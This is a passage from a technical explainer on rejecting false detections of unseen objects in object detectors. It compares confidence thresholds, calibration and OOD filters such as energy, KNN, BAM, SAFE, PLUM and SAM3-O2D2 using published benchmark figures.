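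None of these choices accounts for unseen objects, and including them could change which threshold scores best. In an invented example, a validation set has 100 known objects. At a threshold of 0.5 the detector returns 100 boxes, 80 of them correct, and at 0.7 it returns 75, with 68 correct. F1 is 0.80 at the lower threshold and 0.78 at the higher one, so the engineer picks 0.5. Adding photographs of unseen objects produces 40 more false boxes above 0.5, 15 of them above 0.7. F1 falls to 0.67 at the lower threshold and 0.72 at the higher one, so 0.7 is now the better choice.

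Zhang and colleagues are an exception. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on a fifth of a test set that contains unseen objects, though they applied them to their own estimator's score rather than to ordinary confidence. How well this works depends on how well the sample represents the objects the detector will encounter later. *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, which concerns classifiers, points out that AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds and so does not show which one to use.

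### Why recalibration usually changes nothing

A confidence threshold keeps the detections that score above it and discards the rest. If a detector gives a zebra a "horse" score of 0.90 and a real horse a score of 0.75, any threshold that keeps the horse also keeps the zebra.

*Calibration* can correct a detector's overconfidence by adjusting its confidence scores to match how often detections are right. The definition in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) requires 90 of every 100 detections with a confidence of 0.9 to be correct. A common method is *temperature scaling*, which divides the logits by a constant T before the sigmoid or softmax.

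The zebra's score of 0.90 corresponds to a logit of 2.2, and the horse's 0.75 to a logit of 1.1. With T = 2, the scores fall to 0.75 and 0.63, and the zebra still ranks first. A threshold of 0.80 now removes the false box, but a threshold of 0.94 on the original scores would remove exactly the same boxes. The same is true of any strictly increasing function of the score, because each threshold on the new scores has an equivalent on the old ones. Calibrating on images of known classes also doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.9 will still mean a 90% chance of being correct once unseen objects appear.

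Gilg and colleagues proved a related result for average precision. Let P₁, P₂ and so on be the probabilities that the boxes are correct, in order of confidence. If the boxes are independent and there are G true objects, then:

expected average precision = (1 ÷ G) × Σᵢ Pᵢ × (1 + P₁ + … + Pᵢ₋₁) ÷ i

With two true objects and two boxes whose probabilities of being correct are 0.9 and 0.5, the expected average precision is 0.69 if the better box is ranked first and 0.59 if it is ranked second. Confidence scores affect average precision only by setting this order. Calibration can therefore improve average precision only when boxes with higher confidence are sometimes less likely to be correct, or when identifiable groups of boxes have different success rates at the same confidence.

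Calibration can make a detector less accurate if it erases the ranking of its boxes. Gilg and colleagues divided the confidence scores of CenterNet, a one-stage detector, into seven ranges for each class and box size, then replaced each score with the share of boxes in its range that were correct. Many boxes ended up with equal scores, and mAP fell from 40.1 to 35.7. A version that preserved the order of scores within each group, along with other refinements, reached 40.4.

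### When temperature can change the order

A softmax score depends on all the logits, so temperature scaling can change the ranking of two boxes. Suppose Faster R-CNN, with its 21 outputs, gives a zebra a "horse" logit only 0.5 above "cow", with everything else far behind. For a blurred photograph of a real horse, "horse" is 3 above each of the other 20 outputs. The highest softmax scores are then:

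| Temperature | Zebra, one close rival | Real horse, twenty distant rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

At the usual temperature of 1, the zebra ranks above the horse. A temperature of 0.5 reverses the order, while a temperature of 2 widens the gap. Whether raising or lowering the temperature helps depends on whether objects the detector was never trained on tend to have one other class scoring close to the top class or many scoring far below it.

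In detectors with independent sigmoids, such as RetinaNet and YOLOv8, a temperature shared by all classes doesn't change how the boxes rank by score. Separate temperatures for each class could change whether a "horse" box scores above a "bottle" box.

Huo et al. (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, note that temperature scaling can help to separate known from unknown samples in image classification, but they regard thresholding as a baseline rather than a complete solution. Lee and colleagues compared the highest softmax score with ODIN, which uses temperature scaling, on Faster R-CNN and got mixed results. With VOC as the known classes and COCO as the source of unseen objects, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 72.0% to 57.7%, but AUROC stayed at about 83%. On the driving detector, ODIN also improved FPR95, but AUROC fell by about one point. Temperature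 scaling thus seems to have improved the ranking near the 95% cut-off but not overall.

### What a stricter cut-off costs

Lee and colleagues' results for the highest softmax score, which the literature calls *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), give an idea of what a higher threshold would achieve. Their VOC detector returned 17,155 boxes on known-class images and 1,216 on the COCO images of unseen objects. All of these had already passed the 0.5728 threshold. The FPR95 of 72.04% means that a cut-off that discards 5% of the known-class boxes, about 858, still accepts about 876 of the false ones. It removes only 340. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

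| Known classes and unseen objects | Known-class boxes lost | False boxes removed | False boxes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, COCO | 858 | 340 | 876 |
| VOC, OpenImages | 858 | 552 | 1,619 |
| BDD100K, COCO | 10,317 | 458 | 1,924 |
| BDD100K, OpenImages | 10,317 | 275 | 1,037 |

The ratio of known-class boxes lost to false boxes removed depends on how many images of each kind the test contains, so the percentages are more informative. In the first row, the cut-off removes 5% of the known-class boxes and 28% of the false ones. If a camera produced equal numbers of both, the cut-off would remove five or six false boxes for every known-class box. If it produced 100 known-class boxes for each false one, the cut-off would remove about 18 known-class boxes for every false box.

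The benchmark somewhat overstates how many correct detections the cut-off removes, because some of the 858 lost boxes were probably low-scoring mistakes that it counts as correct. Known objects accidentally left in the "unseen" images also make the cut-off look worse than it is.

These figures show the effect of raising the confidence threshold only if MSP ranks the boxes in the same order as the detector's own confidence. For the VOC detector it should, provided that MSP uses all 21 outputs. Every box has a known-class score above 0.5728, and the outputs add up to 1, so that score is the highest and MSP equals the detector's confidence.

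This equality would no longer hold if the softmax left out the background output. Suppose a zebra scores 0.60 for "horse" and 0.38 for background, while a real horse scores 0.90 for "horse", 0.09 for "cow" and 0.01 for background. Without background, the zebra's score rises to 0.97 and the horse's to 0.91, so the zebra now scores higher. Lee and colleagues don't specify whether they included background. The driving detector's threshold is 0.4006, so the two scores can differ there even with background included. For example, a box could pass with 0.42 for "car" while scoring 0.55 for background.

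In Montoya and colleagues' tests, 88% to 90% of the false detections from a Faster R-CNN model passed the 95% cut-off, compared with 72% to 75% for the same model in Lee and colleagues' VOC tests. Differences in test images, starting thresholds or the treatment of background may explain part of this gap. In both studies, most false detections passed a cut-off at this level.

YOLO models such as YOLOv8 score each class with its own sigmoid. For these models, the highest logit is a better stand-in for the confidence score than the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so the highest logit ranks boxes in the same order as the confidence score. MSP instead measures how far the top class is ahead of the others.

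Wu and colleagues tested both scores on a YOLO model, with VOC as the known classes and OpenImages as the source of unseen objects. FPR95 was 72% for MSP and 92% for the highest logit. If the detector's confidence score is computed from these logits, raising the threshold until it loses 5% of its known-class boxes would remove only about 8% of the false ones, compared with 5% if boxes were discarded at random.

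A likely reason is that many known-class boxes score just above the low default threshold, so discarding the lowest 5% barely raises it. A much higher threshold would remove more false boxes. On near-OOD images, one YOLOv10 model's false detections had an average confidence of 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably remove a large share of them, but it would also remove every correct box scoring between 0.25 and 0.5.

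A more accurate network won't necessarily produce a better ranking. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) studied image classifiers on sets of similar classes, such as bird species and aircraft models. They found that images from unknown classes close to known ones passed thresholds with high confidence, and that stronger image encoders could make the problem worse. This has not been shown for detectors, but near-OOD objects such as zebras pose the same difficulty.

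### Discarding boxes that look more like background

Wu and colleagues' rule for Faster R-CNN, which discards every box whose highest score is for background, raised precision but lowered recall. Their percentages imply that for every 100 labelled objects in VOC, the detector originally returned about 128 boxes, 70 correct and 58 wrong. With the rule, it returned 93, 65 correct and 28 wrong. The rule removed about half of the wrong boxes and 7% of the correct ones. On driving scenes, it removed 56% of the wrong boxes and 11% of the correct ones.

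This trade-off looks much better than the one at the 95% cut-off, but the wrong boxes here come from images of the known classes. Wu and colleagues report that most of the discarded boxes were false positives that fitted their objects poorly, and that many were near the edges of the picture or in difficult light. A box that closely fits a well-lit zebra in the middle of a photograph has none of these features, so this result doesn't show that a higher threshold would remove it.

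The rule also can't remove the most confident errors. Background can have the highest score only if every known class is below 0.5, because the outputs add up to 1. A zebra with a "horse" score of 0.90 has a background score of at most 0.10, so the detector keeps its box. At Lee and colleagues' VOC threshold of 0.5728, the rule would remove nothing. At their driving threshold, it could remove only boxes with scores between about 0.40 and 0.50.

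In 2020, Dhamija and colleagues justified ignoring the background score on the grounds that background outscores the correct class even on known objects. Wu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since background outscored the correct class in only about one in fourteen correct detections on VOC and one in nine on driving scenes. The choice of threshold may explain the difference. Evaluations of average precision include boxes with very low scores, and a correct "horse" box at 0.15 could easily have a background score of 0.70. A user with a threshold of 0.5 would never see that box. The background score may therefore be a poor guide in a benchmark where every extra correct box raises the result, but a useful one at moderate thresholds.

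A fair test would use images that include objects the detector was never trained on, and compare the rule with a higher threshold on confidence alone that gives the same recall. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the background score helps beyond the confidence score.

### Small boxes and boxes at the border

A single threshold can also be stricter for some known objects than for others. Küppers and colleagues found that the calibration error of a two-stage detector on COCO depended on a box's position and size, and grew towards the image borders. Their example is a pedestrian who steps into the road from the side and so first appears at the edge of the image.

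Gilg and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two invented groups of boxes. One group is correct 50% of the time and the other 70%, but the detector gives the less reliable group higher confidence. A threshold of 0.55 falls between the two groups' confidence scores, so it removes the more reliable group and keeps the less reliable one.

Lee and colleagues measured the imbalance with MSP on Faster R-CNN. They grouped the known-class boxes by size and by whether each box touched the image border. A cut-off that rejected 5% of all known-class boxes rejected 12.9% of those in the worst-affected group on VOC, but 46.0% on driving scenes.

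Calibration that takes the box into account can reduce this bias. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) notes that, unlike calibration of the confidence score alone, it can also change the detector's accuracy, because it can move a small box past a large one in the ranking. When Gilg and colleagues calibrated nine detectors separately by box size, mAP changed by between −0.1 and +0.6 points. Faster R-CNN and the other two-stage detector in their tests gained nothing. They suggest that separating region proposals from classification makes a size bias less likely, although Lee and colleagues' figures show that a single cut-off can still be very uneven on such a detector.

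With these corrections, raising the threshold may remove fewer small or half-visible known objects, but the detector can still confuse a horse with a zebra of the same size. If the correction is strictly increasing within each size group, it doesn't change which of the two boxes scores higher.

### Predicting what a threshold will do

The best threshold also depends on the images. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) applied 17 kinds of degradation, including blur, noise and fog, to COCO photographs and measured how well a small YOLOv10 model detected people. The threshold with the highest F1 was about 0.26 on clean images and about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones.

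They then trained a small network to predict the detector's behaviour from its internal features. From one unlabelled image, this monitor estimates the detector's recall, precision and number of false boxes per image at every threshold under the same conditions. A user can then choose the threshold with the best predicted F1, or the highest predicted recall within a given limit on false boxes.

Choosing the threshold for each image in this way raised the average F1 across 18 conditions from 0.641 to 0.660. The best fixed threshold for each condition would have given 0.662. A single lower threshold of 0.175 for all images gave 0.654, about two thirds of the gain from choosing thresholds per image.

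The improvement came from finding more people. Recall rose from 51% to 57%, but false boxes per image more than doubled, from 0.148 to 0.327. Real people get lower scores in degraded images, so the threshold with the best F1 is lower too. A user who worries about false detections would need the other option, a limit on false boxes. With a limit of 0.1 per image, Becker and colleagues achieved a recall of 46.2%, compared with 43.8% for a cautious fixed threshold, and stayed within the limit in all 18 conditions. To do this, they had to make an adjustment using labelled validation images. Without it, the predictions exceeded the limit in about 10 conditions on average.

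Becker and colleagues varied image quality but not object classes. Fog affects the detector's features throughout, whereas a sharp photograph of a zebra may produce much the same features as a photograph of a horse. No one has tested whether a monitor could predict a rise in false detections from images like the zebra photograph. Training it to do so would require labelled images of unseen objects, and even a perfect prediction would only help the user choose a threshold on the existing ranking of detections.

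## Can a separate score on each detected box reject them?

Raising the confidence threshold leaves the detector's own ranking unchanged, and that ranking often places a zebra above a real horse. An OOD filter computes a second score for each box, which may put the two animals in the right order. It works in four steps:

1. The detector runs as usual and returns its boxes, each with a known label and a confidence score above the threshold.
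2. The filter computes a familiarity score for each box, usually from numbers that the detector has already produced.
3. It compares this score with a cut-off, which experimenters usually set at the value that 95% of detections on known-class images reach.
4. It rejects every box below the cut-off, either by deleting the box or by changing its label to "unknown".

An engineer can choose the cut-off without images of unseen objects. The engineer then knows roughly what share of known-class detections the filter will discard, but needs a test with unseen objects to find out how many false detections it will remove.

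### Scores from the logits

The simplest filters use the class logits. Unlike maximum softmax probability (MSP), two common scores fall when all the logits fall together:

maximum logit = the largest of the class logits z₁, z₂, …

energy score = log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

Papers often define energy with a minus sign, which is dropped here so that a higher score means a more familiar object. In the earlier example of a horse and a zebra, the softmax gave both animals 0.80 even though each of the zebra's logits was five lower than the horse's. The maximum logit is 3 for the horse and −2 for the zebra, and the energy scores are 3.22 and −1.78, so either score separates them.

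Energy adds up the evidence for every class, so an unknown object that resembles two classes can score higher than a known object that resembles one. Suppose a zebra has logits of 2 for both "horse" and "cow", a real horse has 2.5 for "horse", and all the other logits are very low. The zebra's energy score is 2.69 and the horse's is 2.50, so energy ranks the zebra as more familiar. MSP would rank the horse higher, with a score of nearly 1 compared with 0.5 for the zebra.

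On Faster R-CNN, energy rejects more unseen objects than MSP when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of known objects. With VOC as the known classes and COCO as the source of unseen objects, Lee and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 57.4% for energy and 72.0% for MSP. Across all cut-offs, the two scores performed almost equally, with an AUROC of 83.6% for energy and 83.2% for MSP.

On a YOLO model, energy barely separated known objects from unseen ones. With VOC as the known classes and OpenImages as the source of unseen objects, Wu and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 93%, close to the 95% that random scores would give. A likely reason is that energy nearly repeats the confidence score in these models. If the "horse" logit is 0.5 and the other nineteen are −6, the energy score is 0.53, almost the same as the maximum logit. The maximum logit, which gives the same ranking as the confidence score,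 had an FPR95 of 92%.

### Distances between features

The detector reduces hundreds or thousands of internal features to one logit per class. Other filters use the features themselves and measure how far a box's list of feature values, its *feature vector*, is from those of known objects.

The *Mahalanobis distance* compares the vector z with the average vector μ of each known class and keeps the smallest result:

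distance = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. Dividing by it gives a deviation more weight on features that vary little among known objects. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 among known horses. A box that is 2 units from the average horse has a distance of (2 ÷ 2)² = 1 if it deviates on the first feature, but (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16 if it deviates on the second.

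The *k-nearest-neighbours* (KNN) score is the distance from a new box's feature vector to the k-th closest feature vector stored from the training images. It doesn't assume that a class forms a single cluster around its average. A horse seen from behind can be far from the average horse and still count as familiar because the training set contains other horses seen from behind. Using the hundredth neighbour instead of the nearest prevents one odd training example from making every box near it look familiar.

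In Lee and colleagues' tests with VOC as the known classes, the Mahalanobis distance on features from near the end of Faster R-CNN did worse than random scores. Its FPR95 was about 97% on both sets of unseen objects, compared with about 60% for KNN.

### BAM: many small regions for each class

Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, take the idea of several clusters per class further. The "boxes" in the full name, Box Abstraction Monitors, are ranges of feature values, so "regions" is less confusing here. To build them for a trained Faster R-CNN:

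1. Run the detector on its training images and collect the 1,024 feature values behind each detection, grouped by predicted class.
2. Split each class into clusters of similar vectors, with a target of 100 to 300 vectors per cluster in their tests.
3. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every feature. These 1,024 ranges define a region.
4. Widen the regions until they contain 95% of the ID detections.

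BAM accepts a "horse" box only if the box's vector lies inside at least one "horse" region, meaning that all 1,024 values fall within that region's ranges. For example, with two features and one region covering 1 to 3 on the first and 0 to 2 on the second, the filter accepts a box whose vector is (2, 1) and rejects one whose vector is (4, 1). A class can have thousands of regions, which together can follow an irregular shape that a single centre and distance could not describe.

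The researchers compared BAM with VOS, which retrains the detector, using three versions of Faster R-CNN. The known classes came from BDD100K and KITTI, another set of driving scenes. BAM had the lower FPR95 in 16 of 18 comparisons, although the gap exceeded ten percentage points in only seven. On one BDD100K detector, BAM accepted 37.8% of the false detections on COCO images, while VOS accepted 48.9%. The unseen objects came from general photographs rather than driving scenes, so these results are little evidence of how well BAM would distinguish similar classes, such as zebras and horses.

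Checking the regions is fast. On KITTI, BAM increased the average processing time from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds. On BDD100K, where "car" alone had 7,000 regions, an image with 1,000 proposals took 94.4 milliseconds instead of 85.4, an increase of about 11%.

### SAFE: a small network trained on distorted images

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small separate network to score its boxes. The network's input comes from the *backbone*, the part of the detector that turns the image into feature maps before later layers detect objects. For each box, SAFE crops the maps from four backbone layers, averages each crop and joins the averages into one vector.

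Wilson and colleagues chose layers that combine two common components, residual connections and batch normalisation. A *residual connection* adds a block's input to its output, which helps preserve differences between images. *Batch normalisation* rescales features using averages from the training data. Earlier research on image classifiers had found that unfamiliar inputs can produce unusually strong activity after this rescaling.

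The small network needs examples of unfamiliar objects, but Wilson and colleagues had none that they could use without making assumptions about the test. They made substitutes by changing the pixels of training images in the direction that most increases the detector's loss:

distorted image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Here ε sets the size of the change. The network learns to tell the features of the original objects from those of the same objects in the distorted images. At test time, the same network scores boxes on real unseen objects. A zebra may not change the features in the way a distorted horse does, so the case for SAFE depends on its results.

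With VOC as the known classes, SAFE reached an FPR95 of 20.1% on OpenImages but did worse on COCO, at 47.4%. The choice of layers mattered. On OpenImages, sixteen randomly chosen layers gave 66.1%, and all sixty layers outside SAFE's four gave 26.7%. But twelve other layers with residual connections gave 24.8%, and on COCO they had a slightly higher AUROC than SAFE's four. These results support using residual layers in general more strongly than using those particular four.

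### PLUM: ranking a box among similar boxes

A distance of 10 may be normal for a small, blurry car and unusually high for a large, clear one. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Known objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, and unseen objects average 2 more than known objects in boxes of the same size. The standard deviation is 1 in every group. A single cut-off of 11.28 keeps 95% of the known objects. It rejects 10% of the small known objects and none of the large ones, but it accepts practically every large unseen object. With a separate cut-off for each size, AUROC rises from 71% to 92% and FPR95 falls from 62% to 36%.

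PLUM, short for Pooled, Leveled, Unit-norm Mahalanobis, applies this idea to Faster R-CNN in five steps:

1. **Pool the features.** PLUM takes the last stage of the backbone, which has 2,048 features at each position, and samples it on a 7 by 7 grid inside the proposal box. It averages the 49 results and scales the vector to a length of 1, so only the relative strengths of the features matter.
2. **Measure the distance.** It computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average and puts a minus sign in front, so a higher score means a more familiar object. The averages and the covariance come from the detector's own boxes on half of the training images, with the predicted labels standing in for the true ones.
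3. **Find the group.** PLUM sorts boxes into four size levels, with boundaries where the square root of the box's area is 112, 224 and 448 pixels. It also separates boxes that touch the image border from those that don't, which makes eight groups.
4. **Correct for size within the group.** Scores still change with size inside a group, so PLUM fits a straight line to score against the logarithm of area and subtracts it. A quarter of the training images supply the boxes for this fit.
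5. **Rank the box.** PLUM compares the corrected score with reference boxes from the remaining quarter of the images, using only those in the same group.

The result of the last step is:

u = (1 + number of reference boxes with an equal or lower score) ÷ (n + 1)

where n is the number of reference boxes in the group. If a group has 99 reference boxes and two of them score lower than the new box, u is 3 ÷ 100, or 0.03. A filter with a cut-off of 0.05 rejects the box. The giraffe that Faster R-CNN labelled "horse" with a confidence of 0.96 had a u of 0.002, while a real horse had 0.92.

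Most of the gain on VOC comes from grouping boxes by size. With one ranking for all boxes, the average AUROC over the two sets of unseen objects was 74.2%. Ranking each size level separately raised it to 91.8%. Also grouping boxes by border contact added nothing, and the size correction then raised it to 93.0%. Separating the border boxes did help on BDD100K, where a 5% cut-off with size levels alone rejected 36.2% of the known-class boxes in the worst group. The separation reduced this to 5.3%.

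PLUM does not solve the hardest cases. In one of Lee and colleagues' published examples, a zebra passes the test because it resembles a horse. PLUM also did worst on the smallest VOC boxes. Its AUROC on COCO was 84.8% for those boxes, compared with 94.2% for boxes that were two size levels larger and away from the border.

### What the bound on false alarms guarantees

In statistical terms, u is a p-value for the hypothesis that the box covers a known object. If it does, the chance that u is 0.05 or less is at most 5% in every group, and the same holds for any other cut-off.

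The proof is a counting argument that ranks the new box's score together with the 99 reference scores. If the new box is an ordinary known object, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has at most a 5% chance of being among the five lowest. The argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, and it works for any familiarity score, good or bad.

It does require the new score to be *exchangeable* with the reference scores, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. PLUM's reference boxes come from the detector's training images, and the detector may produce more typical features for those than for new photographs. Boxes from the same image also tend to resemble each other. A camera in fog would violate the assumption more seriously, because its boxes would differ systematically from the reference boxes.

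Lee and colleagues therefore add a second bound that does not need exchangeability. Under this bound, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus δ. The value of δ is the largest amount by which the share of new known-class boxes scoring below any of the low reference scores exceeds the expected share. On validation images, δ was at most 3.0 percentage points for VOC and 5.2 for BDD100K. With a single ranking for all boxes, it reached 27.0 and 49.1 points. At a cut-off of 0.05, the actual share of rejected boxes ranged from 0.8% to 7.5% across the VOC groups and from 2.6% to 5.8% across the BDD100K groups.

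The fewer reference examples a group has, the higher its lowest possible u. On BDD100K, the group of large boxes away from the border had only 68 examples, so u could not fall below 1 ÷ 69, or 0.014. With a cut-off of 0.01, PLUM could never reject a box in that group.

The bound covers only known objects, so it doesn't guarantee that PLUM rejects any minimum share of unseen objects. It also applies to each size and border group rather than each class, so PLUM could reject 15% of the sheep and 2% of the cars and still satisfy it.

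### Which layer holds the information

Lee and colleagues computed the same distance at different layers of Faster R-CNN to find which layer gives the best features. The table shows the average AUROC over COCO and OpenImages, both with all boxes ranked together and with boxes ranked by group, as in PLUM.

| Layer, from early to late | VOC, one ranking | VOC, by group | BDD100K, one ranking | BDD100K, by group |
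|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone stage 2 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 53.5 | 89.6 |
| Backbone stage 3 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 51.8 | 92.3 |
| Backbone stage 4 | 63.5 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| Backbone stage 5 (last) | 74.2 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| First layer of the classifier | 54.7 | 60.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| Second layer of the classifier | 58.5 | 65.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| Logits | 78.0 | 76.9 | 86.8 | 84.1 |

On VOC, the logits are the best layer when all boxes are ranked together, but the last backbone stage is far ahead when boxes are ranked in separate size groups. An experimenter who ignored box size when testing layers would have picked the logits. This helps explain the poor results of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Moving it from the classifier's second layer to the backbone added 15.7 points on VOC, and ranking by group added 6.5, but doing both added 34.5.

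Lee and colleagues attribute the drop after the backbone to the later layers being trained only to find and name the known classes, which doesn't push them to preserve the features that distinguish a zebra from a horse. This explanation fits the earlier one-feature example, where rejecting an unseen object required a second feature that the score did not use. But a low AUROC for a distance doesn't prove that the information is gone. A few informative features can have little influence on a distance that combines thousands, and a trained classifier might still find them.

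Some of the separation between VOC and OpenImages detections may come from the look of the photographs rather than from the objects. Stage 2, an early stage that mostly captures local patterns such as edges and textures, separated the two with an AUROC of 93.3% with ranking by group, almost as well as the last stage at 94.5%. On COCO the gap between the stages was much wider, with 80.4% for stage 2 and 91.5% for the last stage.

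Deformable DETR showed a similar pattern on VOC, where the grouped score had an AUROC of 92.9% on the backbone and 48.8% on the decoder, the part that produces the boxes. But on BDD100K, ranking by group lowered the backbone's AUROC from 95.8% to 94.4%. Only 2.7% of the known-class boxes in BDD100K touched the image border, compared with about a third of the false ones. Border boxes tend to have large distances whatever they contain, which helps a single ranking separate false boxes from known-class ones, and ranking by group removes that help.

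### Filters compared with a stricter threshold

Lee and colleagues ran most of these scores on the same boxes from the same Faster R-CNN. In this table, each cell gives FPR95 followed by AUROC, both in percent:

| Score | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0 / 83.2 | 74.6 / 81.4 | 80.8 / 75.9 | 79.0 / 77.1 |
| Energy | 57.4 / 83.6 | 59.7 / 82.6 | 60.0 / 77.5 | 56.0 / 79.2 |
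| Mahalanobis | 96.9 / 58.0 | 97.6 / 55.4 | 57.0 / 88.1 | 59.5 / 87.1 |
| KNN | 60.3 / 84.7 | 60.8 / 82.0 | 42.5 / 90.1 | 39.4 / 90.8 |
| SAFE | 51.1 / 78.6 | 24.0 / 90.7 | 23.9 / 92.0 | 14.0 / 95.3 |
| VOS (retrained detector) | 46.4 / 89.6 | 54.4 / 85.7 | 45.9 / 86.5 | 37.0 / 88.7 |
| PLUM | 44.2 / 91.5 | 29.3 / 94.5 | 24.4 / 95.1 | 13.9 / 97.5 |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every column, but SAFE matches or beats PLUM's FPR95 in three of the four. VOS produces its own boxes, so its row is less directly comparable. Some of SAFE's advantage may come from differences between the image collections, because its scores also differ on boxes that contain no object.

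For the VOC detector, the MSP row shows the effect of a higher threshold. It removes 340 of the 1,216 false boxes on the COCO images, but also 858 known-class boxes. For the same loss of known-class boxes, KNN removes about 483 false boxes, energy 518, SAFE 595 and PLUM 679. PLUM removes twice as many false boxes as the threshold but still leaves 537. On OpenImages, the threshold removes 552 of 2,171 false boxes, PLUM about 1,536 and SAFE about 1,649.

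SAFE's advantage over MSP can depend on the chosen cut-off. With VOC and COCO, SAFE has a much better FPR95 but a lower AUROC. The lower AUROC means that at some cut-offs a plain threshold on MSP must remove more false boxes than SAFE for the same loss of correct ones.

Whether a filter is worth using also depends on how common unseen objects are. In the earlier example, where a camera produces 100 known-class boxes for every false one, PLUM discards about nine known-class boxes for each false box it removes, half as many as the threshold does. Even a filter that removed every false box would discard five for each, because the cut-off is set to lose 5% of known-class boxes. Where unseen objects are rare, a cut-off that keeps 99% or more of the known-class boxes may be better, but FPR95 does not measure how the filters compare at that setting.

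### Do filters work better on YOLO or on Faster R-CNN?

Wu and colleagues give two incompatible answers in their 2025 paper, both citing the same 2024 study by He, Wu and Bensalem. In the introduction, they report a "substantial drop" in performance when researchers moved filters from Faster R-CNN to YOLO, but in their review of earlier work, they call the YOLO results "considerably superior".

Published figures for the usual VOC and OpenImages test suggest that the answer depends on the score. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with two independent sets of results for Faster R-CNN:

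| Score | YOLO, Wu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, Lee and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72 | 75 | 73 |
| Energy | 93 | 60 | 59 |
| Mahalanobis | 85 | 98 | 96 |
| KNN | 54 | 61 | 56 |
| BAM | 53 | – | – |

Energy does far worse on YOLO, Mahalanobis does somewhat better, and MSP and KNN are about equal. The detectors differ in accuracy and in confidence threshold, so small gaps mean little.

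Wu and colleagues' own counts on their near-OOD and far-OOD images also show no clear winner. A KNN filter removed 44% to 60% of the false detections from YOLOv10 models, 38% to 62% of those from Faster R-CNN, and 29% to 42% of those from RT-DETR. The filter needs only about 0.3 milliseconds per prediction and 4 megabytes of memory.

Unusual known objects partly explain the weak YOLO results. The KNN filter scored some VOC birds with rare shapes or colours as less familiar than most unseen objects, so keeping 95% of the known-class boxes requires a more permissive cut-off. When Wu and colleagues removed such outliers from the test, the FPR95 of both KNN and BAM fell to 45%. However, they identified the outliers by feature distance, which KNN also measures, so some of the improvement came from how they chose the outliers. A deployed detector would also still encounter the unusual birds.

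### Filters that use a large pretrained model

All the filters so far depend on what a detector with ten or twenty classes has learned. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) instead checks each label with SAM3, a large model that finds every instance of whatever a text prompt names. Suppose a detector labels an elephant "cow". The filter prompts SAM3 with "cow" and looks for SAM3 boxes that overlap the detector's box with an IoU of at least 0.2. The highest confidence among these boxes is the familiarity score. If SAM3 finds no cow there, the filter rejects the detection.

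This filter needs only the known label that the detector has already chosen, so unlike an open-vocabulary detector, it can reject an animal that nobody thought to name in a prompt. It still relies on SAM3 being able to tell that animal from a cow.

Görnhardt and colleagues tested the filter on Deformable DETR and compared it with RONIN, an earlier filter that uses an image generator. RONIN redraws the contents of each box as the predicted class, then measures how well the original, the redrawn version and the label match. Following RONIN's setup, the main test used only the first 400 images of VOC, COCO and OpenImages and the first 200 of BDD100K. Each cell again gives FPR95 and AUROC:

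| Filter | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RONIN | 25.4 / 92.3 | 18.9 / 93.1 | 26.0 / 92.9 | 23.3 / 91.9 |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 6.6 / 97.5 | 16.5 / 94.6 | 4.6 / 98.5 | 5.0 / 98.4 |

At the 95% cut-off on VOC and COCO, SAM3-O2D2 removes about 93% of the false boxes. PLUM removed 57% of the false boxes from its Deformable DETR, but that result is for the full image sets. On BDD100K, both filters have results for the full sets. SAM3-O2D2 had an FPR95 (the share of false boxes kept at the 95% cut-off) of 5.3% on COCO and 3.3% on OpenImages, compared with 37.3% and 19.3% for PLUM. Small differences in setup are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

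A harder test used the whole COCO validation set, where known and unseen objects can appear in the same photograph, so a method cannot separate them by the source of the image. FPR95 rose to 16.2% for SAM3-O2D2 and 51.2% for RONIN. Of the results in this section, the 16.2% is probably the best guide to performance on ordinary scenes, although it excludes boxes that match no labelled object.

At the 95% cut-off on VOC, the filter from Görnhardt and colleagues rejected 5% of known-class detections. Detector mistakes, such as a wrong class or a box on nothing, made up 4.73 percentage points of that 5%, and only 0.27 points were correct detections that SAM3 failed to confirm. The usual measure counts the whole 5% as losses, so it greatly overstates the harm this filter does. Nobody has published this breakdown for PLUM or SAFE, whose losses may include more correct detections.

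The remaining errors reflect which objects SAM3 includes in each class. The filter rejected a "chair" that was closer to an armchair, and it accepted a pineapple that the detector had labelled "potted plant". It also performed worse on small objects (90.8% AUROC) than on large ones (98.3%).

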